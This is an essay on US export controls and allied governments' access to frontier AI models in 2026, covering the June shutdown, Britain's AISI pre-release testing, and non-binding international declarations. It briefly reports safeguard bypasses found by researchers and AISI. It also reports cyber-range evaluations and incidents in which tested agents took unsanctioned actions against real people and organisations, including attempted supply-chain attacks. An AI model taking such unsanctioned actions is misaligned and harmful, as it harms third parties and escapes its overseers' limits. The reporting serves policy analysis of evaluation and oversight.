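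Commerce could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). According to the essay, this argument is unconvincing because BIS has said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein has suggested a different theory, in which an individual answer could be controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item. However, the directive covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such items. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the lawsuit did little to help customers during the shutdown.

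A published rule would let allies see a control in advance and argue for country exemptions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could list models above a stated technical threshold in an existing category for items it has not yet classified. Kessler said he expects more rules on frontier releases, though he also told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

### The June 2026 shutdown

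The table shows who could use each model as the restrictions changed.

| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General public | Small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the directive | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain partners | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | No customers until the next day | Selected US organisations |
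| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access | General public, worldwide | Selected US organisations, with talks about others |

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a British engineer visiting Texas and cut off an American in London, whom the directive did not cover. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and therefore shut out everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

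The shutdown seems to have taken longer than the 90 minutes that Commerce reportedly allowed, a figure also given in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison was sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute that evening, and his log shows the first failure at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived (Willison 2026). Anthropic may have disconnected users in stages, or the deadline may have been less strict than reported. The first failure came at nearly 3 a.m. on Saturday in London, which may be why Chatham House dates the shutdown to Saturday.

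After two weeks of negotiations, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that its work with the government had produced "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). His letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the approved partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A British citizen working for one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while cyber defenders employed by the British government could not.

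Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because officials could approve its short list of known users by name, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5, the public model, returned worldwide the next day through Anthropic's own services, and the company said the big cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible. Mythos 5, the restricted model, did not return to foreign partners then. Although no licence was needed any more, access still depended on the informal approval process, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other domestic and international partners in Glasswing.

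As the dispute ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick reports of serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier to address the reported problem, though the classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often. Allied users got this more restrictive version too. The promises do not include notice to allied governments before another shutdown, and Axios points out that Commerce can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

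### The reasons for the directive

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

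Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed nothing dangerous unique to the model. In its own tests, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could find the same software flaws. If those results are right, cutting off British or Japanese users did little to keep that capability from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic also argued in its 12 June statement that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

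Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside Commerce, carries out such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency order. Still, Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a general way around any current model's safeguards, and officials could reasonably have worried that a narrow weakness was an early sign of a larger one.

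The administration was already in court with Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that Washington made a public example of the company to show what it could do. The dispute may have made officials less patient, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in the same month. An ally that chooses its supplier carefully can still lose access because of a domestic American dispute.

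### What allies and the NSA lost

The Five Eyes governments lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and any of their agencies with a place in Glasswing would have lost Mythos 5 too. Chatham House says the directive barred cyber defenders from partner countries, among others. A ministry that used Fable 5 to draft documents could switch to Opus 4.8 the same night, but a team searching for software flaws had no equal replacement if, as Anthropic claims, Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model.

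The EU probably lost an offer of access to Mythos rather than a service its staff were already using. Chatham House writes that the EU lost access days after Anthropic offered it, but on 1 July a Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic to gain access through Glasswing. In the meantime, the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model.

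Parts of the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 as a side effect of a directive aimed at foreigners. The loss may have been damaging, since Anthropic engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Washington could repair such damage by approving American agencies by name, and the exemption of 26 June included some agencies but no foreign organisations.

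### The G7 "trusted partners" proposal

In June, while the models were unavailable, G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Chatham House reports attempts there to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give certain countries access to the most advanced AI capabilities. It warns that such talk will increase fears of a gap in capability and cyber security between those countries and the rest. According to RUSI, Trump said after meeting company leaders at the summit that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. His statement did not commit the United States to anything on allied access.

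No agreed text or list of members appears to have followed. The choice of members would matter, since a scheme limited to the G7 would leave out Australia and New Zealand. States outside the G7 also want a place. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should be part of the process, so that they apply similar standards rather than simply having controls imposed on them. He was asking for a role in designing the controls, which is more than a promise of access.

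Even a firm exemption for G7 countries might not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because Anthropic could not tell British users from Chinese ones and would still have had to shut out the public. An exemption can work at short notice only if the developer already knows who its users are. That is feasible for a government department or hospital with a verified account, but much harder for millions of private customers.

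## How allied governments test models before release

A government testing body should be one of the easiest users to exempt from a hurried order, but Britain's AISI missed at least one important American model in the autumn of 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and would need legislation to get it.

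### AISI's arrangements with developers

AISI began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24, within months of its creation. It lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards. More is known about the terms of similar American agreements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes memorandums that gave CAISI's predecessor access to the two companies' models before and after release but did not legally bind the companies. If AISI's agreements are similar, a developer could stop giving it models without breaking the law, and probably without breaching a contract.

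In April 2024 AISI also agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share access to them. Late that year the two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

Testers get a different version of a model from the one ordinary customers buy. Its safeguards may be switched off, because testers learn little about whether a model could attack a network if it refuses to try. The model may also be unfinished, so AISI sometimes tests more than one checkpoint, a version saved at a particular stage of development.

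Access seems to have no standard length. AISI had weeks with Fable 5, and a minister told the House of Lords in June that very few other organisations had received both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Cabinet Office spokesperson said on 9 September that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). Access can also continue after AISI publishes its first results, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

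### The test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, capture the flag, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

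The harder kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. AISI's range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from mapping the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt.

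Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only 10 attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos Preview's true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps is more informative because it also measures progress by models that never finish.

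AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That increase alone could be luck, but the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that tested only the earlier version would probably have underestimated the model.

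The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, with no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with security software on its machines and no deliberately planted attack route. It published the results on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both Astra models had their safeguards disabled and faced no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting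 position than AISI had intended.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity range took five months to design, build and secure, yet a model solved it the first time AISI used the range. A testing body that loses access to the newest models can no longer judge how hard its next test needs to be.

### What a government can do with the results

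Developers can use the results to fix their models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Safeguards have also improved. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement from DSIT, the British technology ministry, says that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

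A government can also use the results to warn people. After the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. AISI also advises ministers directly, and in November it wrote to the Prime Minister that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times.

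Permission to test a model does not let the rest of the government use it. A ministry that wants to search its own systems for flaws needs accounts for its staff, working safeguards and a supplier that will keep the service running. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Such work depends on permission to use a model, and testing whether a model can attack a fictional company's network does not fix flaws in real networks. Keeping testing and use separate also has a practical benefit, since a developer would probably hesitate to give AISI a model without safeguards if other departments could then use it.

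### Mythos 5.1 and the "US first" request

AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, so Anthropic had not singled out his institute. He added that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra.

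On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "because they're American companies", and said the policy had applied to every new frontier model.

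That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished with the model first. The claim fits Mythos 5.1 better. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold that model from AISI, which is plausible. But the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's report, the date of the request is unclear, and, according to Business Standard, Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. Before the request became public, British officials had told the Financial Times they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

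The number of models AISI missed is also unclear. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro counts these as further models that AISI missed, but neither company had confirmed this.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan. The restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's (2026) summary, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Narayan confirmed the news in a speech the next day and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. Only the British side seems to have confirmed the reversal. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US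 reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

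Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Anthropic's restricted models, it was at least 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1. The Zero Energy results show that AISI has since had access to a recent OpenAI model, and it plans to test other companies' models. It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

### The argument for testing in America first

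A model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. The United States has an ordinary interest in repairing its own systems before more people can use the model.

Testing also carries risks. AISI disclosed an incident in 2026 in which AI agents in a routine cyber test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services it gets from others. The White House does not appear to have cited this incident. Other bodies have had similar problems. Mint mentions an Australian government website among the systems that models reportedly targeted during testing, and Australia's prime minister attributed the intrusion to an OpenAI model.

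Keeping models from AISI does little to prevent theft if a spy service can easily steal them from the developers. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

Delay harms allied defences. When American testing leads a software company to issue a patch, Britain benefits too, because the patch usually works everywhere. But many weaknesses come from how a particular organisation has set up its network, and only that organisation can fix them. It needs to know how urgent the work is, and AISI's results help the NCSC advise it.

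Haigh cited AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, which leaves little warning before attackers can run comparable models without anyone's permission. If American agencies took the full 30 days the executive order allows and AISI started only afterwards, the wait would use up a sixth to a quarter of those four to six months. The request, as Politico described it, had no stated time limit.

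Delay also weakens independent checks. On 28 September AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An American agency might have found the same thing, but it would have reported to an administration that was dismissing warnings about AI's dangers. AISI has more political distance, but it isn't fully independent because it needs the developers' goodwill to get the next model.

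A short American head start seems defensible for models with unusual cyber capabilities, but the policy the official described covers every new frontier model. Both institutes could instead test a model at the same time, as they did in the joint evaluations of 2024, although American agencies would then have less time to patch their systems before anyone else saw the model.

RUSI describes a broader shift in testing bodies from "safety" towards "security", including AISI's change of name and CAISI's new focus on national security. The shift may help AISI be heard by security officials in Washington. It also makes it more natural for the United States to keep early access for itself.

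### The international network

Most allies have much less direct contact with developers than Britain, and might hope to gain access through the international network of testing institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

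The membership does not match any of the security or supply-chain groupings. For example, only six of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration are members, and New Zealand is the only Five Eyes country missing.

The institutes mainly work on how to test. *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*, an announcement from Japan AISI, covers the network's second and third joint exercises, whose reports came out in 2025. One exercise was on testing language models in many languages. The other was on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security threats.

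In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, scores each answer without a human judge. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, says the guidance is for organisations that assess AI for governments and businesses. Shared methods let institutes compare results and save a new institute some time, but it still has to obtain a model to test.

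Membership in the network does not appear to give anyone access to unreleased models. Britain coordinated the network in 2026 but did not get Mythos 5.1, and neither did the other members outside the United States. The United States has not presented the network as a way to share its models, either. In February, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

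Smaller agreements have similar limits. In May AISI agreed to share research findings and good practice with its Australian counterpart, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety. In November the Prime Minister said he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI can lend its tools and share much of what it learns, but it probably could not share an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

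An institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's consent. In July AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it performed worse than the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. AISI separately found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute without access to closed models could therefore still learn roughly what they can do by testing open ones, but only some months after attackers with access to the closed models could find out.

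## What the promises say, and what they cannot cover

Coalition members can cite four recent texts that touch on access to American AI: a communiqué by the Five Eyes countries' security ministers, the Pax Silica Declaration, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership and the San Francisco Declaration. Governments issued all four, and no developer signed any. None names a particular model or service or sets a penalty for a government that breaks its promises.

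### "Timely access" in the Five Country communiqué

The Five Eyes countries' home affairs and domestic security ministers meet as the Five Country Ministerial, which is separate from their agencies' intelligence sharing. They met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, two months after the June shutdown. In their communiqué, which appears in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they commit to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models".

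The ministers list access here as one example of collaboration with companies, so they have undertaken to pursue it with developers, not to supply anything to each other. They do not specify who should get access, which could mean police forces, cyber security agencies or private businesses. They also do not define "timely", so a government could use the word for a wait of one week or six months.

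These ministers also do not control the American decisions that matter most, which the Commerce Department and the White House make. The UK government classes the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) as a policy paper, which fairly describes its legal weight.

Six days after the meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, and within a month it emerged that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. Britain would have struggled to show that either step broke the communiqué, because Washington could reply that access after American testing was still timely. The ministers had discussed in Sydney which model characteristics might call for additional government scrutiny, so they expected some restrictions.

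The communiqué still has some value because it puts an American minister's name to the idea that the Five Eyes should have access to frontier models. An allied minister can quote it when lobbying Washington.

### Access and protection in the Pax Silica texts

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains the wording most favorable to an ally. Its signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack of technological advancements" behind the AI economy, and they list "frontier foundation models" among the parts of the supply chain on which they want to work together. An ally could combine the two passages to argue that the United States has promised to try to share its frontier models.

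That is a reasonable reading, but it gives the ally little assurance, because a government that promises to try also judges whether it has tried hard enough. The Declaration does not make every signatory a "trusted partner", and its signatories also support enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access". Washington could cite those words to justify a cut-off as easily as an ally could cite the promise of access to oppose one. The Declaration has no clause on how long it lasts or how a state leaves.

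A text's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. The EU called the will of the parties the most important element in its reply to a questionnaire from the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation. It also cited cases that courts decided based on a text's actual terms and the circumstances of its adoption. In one, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1978, Greece argued that a joint communiqué committed Turkey to let the court settle their dispute over the Aegean seabed. The judges accepted that a communiqué can bind states but found no such commitment in this one's wording or circumstances.

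By that test, Pax Silica is clearly non-binding. The Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions with the Department of State* (2026) calls it a "non-binding instrument" in its title. According to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27*, the United States assured the European Commission that the agreement was not legally binding and carried no financial obligations. An EU member that lost access to a model could hardly argue that both sides had meant to be bound.

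Many members wanted it this way. Seven EU governments had reservations in March, and the Commission used the American assurances to win them over. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes a statement to the Council in which the Commission also insisted that joining would not affect the EU's own export controls, screening of foreign investment or freedom to regulate. The Europeans are badly placed to ask Washington to give up its discretion when they have kept their own.

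The non-binding form also made joining quicker. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) explains that a binding agreement on these subjects would have needed the European Parliament's consent under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It also argues that leaving can become difficult even without a legal duty to stay, and points to a proposed $250 million fund for critical minerals, a training programme designed with Stanford University, and the risk that states outside the group will look like less reliable partners. These pressures would make it harder for a European government to leave, but they would do little to stop the United States from withholding a model.

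The EU did ask for a firm assurance on chips. It joined on the understanding that a joint statement with the United States in August 2025 guaranteed its access to advanced semiconductors, and the Commission planned to seek confirmation that no export restrictions would apply. Agence Europe mentions no equivalent request about models. The Commission wrote its statement shortly before the June shutdown, when losing a model may have seemed less likely than running short of chips.

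European governments do not seem to have joined Pax Silica to get access to models. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) presents the benefits of membership as more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and greater economic security. The European Commission emphasised supply chains, competitiveness and technological sovereignty when it signed. Neither mentioned access to frontier models, although Fable 5 was switched off for everyone at the time.

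The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is even more cautious. Its 35 signatories "express our desire", "aim", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend". They intend to expand access to computing power through partnerships with industry, but for models, open or closed, they intend only to "advance innovation". Their clearest commitment concerns their own laws, and MLex summarises the statement as a preference for pro-growth policy over strict regulation. The signatories therefore offer American developers a friendlier market without any promise that those developers will serve it.

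The San Francisco Declaration, which has ten signatories, recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in its preamble. The main part is about protection. As reprinted by Tulsa Today, it defines sensitive technologies broadly enough to include software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile state a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The weights of a frontier model would surely qualify, so the signatories have agreed that guarding them is a shared task, but not that anyone should receive them.

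One of the five proposed working groups would cover AI adoption in important sectors. Members could raise the issue of access to models there, since a hospital can't adopt a model it can't obtain. They could also cite the declaration's support for "reducing excessive dependencies" to justify building a fallback, although that phrase probably refers to dependence on China.

| Text | Who made the commitment | Closest wording on access | Models mentioned |
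|---|---|---|---|
| Five Country communiqué | Security ministers of the Five Eyes countries | "enabling timely access", with industry | Frontier models in general |
| Pax Silica Declaration | All signatories | "endeavor to provide access" to trusted partners | Frontier foundation models, as a class |
| AI Opportunity statement | 35 countries | "expand access to AI compute" | Open and closed models in general |
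| San Francisco Declaration | Ten countries | "mutually beneficial access", in the preamble | None |

### Six possible assurances, from weak to strong

A coalition that wanted to promise more could choose among at least six assurances. The order below runs roughly from those that leave the supplier the most freedom to those that leave it the least. The order is an imperfect guide to their value, because a hospital and a cyber defence agency have different needs.

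*Consultation* means that the United States hears an ally's objections before it restricts a model. Washington gives up little by agreeing to this, because the ally has no veto. Consultation protects against harm that officials cause inadvertently, and the June directive's effect on allied cyber defenders may well have been an example. The EU has been seeking something similar. Axios reported in July that an EU delegation was in the United States to settle how often a new technology dialogue would meet and at what level, and that the dialogue would probably cover frontier models. Regular meetings would not help with an order that takes effect within hours unless each side also had a contact it could reach the same day.

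*Advance notice* gives users time to move to another model. A ministry that uses AI to draft letters might need an afternoon, while a bank that must retest its fraud checks might need months, so a notice period long enough for the ministry could be useless to the bank. If officials are closing off a dangerous weakness, notice also gives attackers more time to exploit it. Washington could warn allied governments in confidence, but then hospitals and banks could not openly prepare.

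None of the four texts promises notice of a cut-off. The planned US-China channel, which VOA reports is not yet operational, would carry warnings of serious AI incidents, not of cut-offs. Still, it shows that Washington is willing to discuss formal notification about AI with another government.

A promise of *treatment equal to US users* protects against discrimination. It would have helped from 26 June, when selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 and foreign ones did not, and again in September with Mythos 5.1. It would not have restored Fable 5, because Anthropic had shut out American customers too. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for Australia to receive priority access to the most capable American tools. Priority would put Australia ahead of other foreign countries,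 but not necessarily level with the United States. With full equality, American agencies would lose the head start they want for repairing their own systems.

A *guaranteed minimum period before withdrawal* promises the service itself for a set time, such as a year after release. A hospital could then decide whether a model is worth building into its systems. The developer would have to keep an old model running, and the US government would have to let it. If researchers found two months after release that the model could help attackers break into power stations, the US government would still be committed to ten more months of access, and would almost certainly break the promise.

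A guarantee of access to older models would be easier to keep. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, so switching off an older closed model may do little to hinder an attacker who can download a comparable one. Washington could therefore promise, at fairly low risk, continued access to models more than, say, six months old. That would cover much routine government work, but it would not be enough for cyber defenders, who need the newest models because attackers will soon have similar ones.

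*Service from computers in the member's territory* protects against a broken network connection and, if the contract reserves the machines, against being served last when computing power is short. The host government also gains some leverage because it controls the land, the electricity and ultimately the building. But an American operator could still switch the service off. Anthropic is considering Australia among a handful of countries for a second set of data centres to train its models, according to HeadTopics. Such a site could put the weights of unreleased models in Australia without giving any Australian the right to use them. Each extra site also gives thieves another building to enter and more employees to bribe.

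The strongest assurance is *weights held by the member or a third party*, because nobody can switch off the member's copy remotely. A third party, usually called an escrow agent, would release the copy to the member only after an agreed event, such as an interruption of more than 30 days. Software buyers have long made similar arrangements for source code in case a supplier goes bankrupt.

An escrow agent in the United States would have to obey an American order not to release the weights. An agent abroad could hold them outside American control, but sending them there would be an export, which the United States could block. The United States would therefore have to accept the risk of letting the weights leave before any crisis, while relations were still good. Accepting that risk in advance makes the assurance dependable, but it is also why governments and developers will be slow to offer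 it.

Holding the weights protects an ally because nobody can switch off its copy, but nobody could switch off a stolen copy either. Misuse also becomes harder to control. A state with the weights could leave out the classifiers that run alongside a public model such as Fable 5, and could retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. The developer could no longer see suspicious use or ban the people responsible.

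Encryption only partly reduces the danger. The coalition could divide the decryption key among several holders, so that no single holder could open the file. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the machines in use remain a target. If every holder had to agree, each could also veto the ally's access, which would bring back some of the dependence that escrow was meant to remove.

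### Why future models are harder to promise

An ally can test an existing model and decide what access to it is worth, but it can't do this for a model that a company might build in two years. If the United States promised to share every future frontier model, the promise would include any that might help design a biological weapon or disable a country's hospitals. Allies would expect the United States to break its promise if such a model appeared, so they would not believe it.

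Washington could instead promise to share any model that scores below an agreed level of danger. But the NSA's test of cyber capabilities is classified, so an ally could not check whether American officials had excluded a model fairly. An allied testing body could run its own tests only if it had the model. The rule would also tend to withhold the models that cyber defenders want most, because attackers can use the same ability to find flaws.

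The US government's promises do not bind developers either, who might abandon a project, keep the model for their own use or charge more than an ally can pay. The White House says companies alone decide on releases, and if that is right, the administration cannot promise anyone the next model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cites anonymous sources who say the administration now chooses the recipients. If they are right, it could promise considerably more, but only by admitting to a power it denies having.

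American policy has changed quickly even under one president. Trump issued an order on testing frontier models in June, and less than four months later he was endorsing what he called corporate "self-policing". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as an apparent shift in the other direction. In October the administration announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its findings could change policy again.

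Elections add to the uncertainty. Trahan thinks the administration's position could shift now that Democrats have a majority in Congress. That might help allies, especially if Congress wrote preferential access into law. A law would be harder to undo than a communiqué, but it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and a later Congress could repeal it.

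Even a binding treaty would probably include a national security exception. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, lets a state take certain actions that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. No government would readily give up this freedom over a technology whose dangers it can't predict. The EU kept control of its own export restrictions when it joined Pax Silica.

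Allies would do better to ask Washington to narrow the exception. For example, Washington could agree to give written reasons for any restriction on allied users, and to let the restriction lapse after 14 days unless a named official renewed it. The June directive lasted 18 days, so this rule would have forced a new decision by day 14. Officials might have renewed the directive, but they would have had to consider allies separately and explain their decision. Such a promise also works for models not yet built, because it concerns how officials decide rather than what they will supply.

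### What delays and interruptions could cost

A simple model gives a sense of how far behind late access might leave a member. Suppose the length of task the leading AI model can handle, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, doubles every T months. If that length is L now, d months ago it was L × 2^(−d/T). A member that receives every model d months late therefore always has a model that can handle tasks 2^(−d/T) times as long as the leading model can.

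The table uses two assumed doubling times. All the delays are assumptions too.

| Delay | Member's level if T = 4 months | Member's level if T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 91% |
| 3 months | 59% | 74% |
| 6 months | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |

With a four-month doubling time, the longest tasks an ally could handle would be about 16 per cent shorter than the leader's if the American head start were one month, and almost 90 per cent shorter if it were a year. If the delay stays constant, so does the percentage, but the gap in hours grows. With a three-month delay, an ally could handle tasks of about 9.5 hours when the leader reached 16 hours, a gap of 6.5 hours, and about 19 hours when the leader reached 32, a gap of 13 hours.

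However, task length is a poor measure of usefulness. A ministry that mostly needs summaries and translations may lose almost nothing by using last year's model, but a cyber defence team could lose far more than the formula implies, because some abilities appear suddenly, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in AISI's hardest cyber test.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but companies release models at irregular intervals. A three-month delay might span no important releases, or two. The doubling time could change, and even a correct trend would not show whether the ally could use another company's model while it waited.

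A second calculation assumes that each new release carries an independent 20 per cent chance of interruption for the ally. The chance of uninterrupted access across five releases is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. If an assurance halved the risk to 10 per cent per release, that chance would rise to 59 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent would require cutting the risk to about 2 per cent per release. An ally could therefore face a low risk with each release but a substantial risk of interruption over several years.

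The 20 per cent figure is an illustrative assumption. The events of 2026 are too few to support an estimate, and any estimate would depend on whether GPT-5.6's two-week delay counts as an interruption. The calculation treats such a delay the same as a permanent loss.

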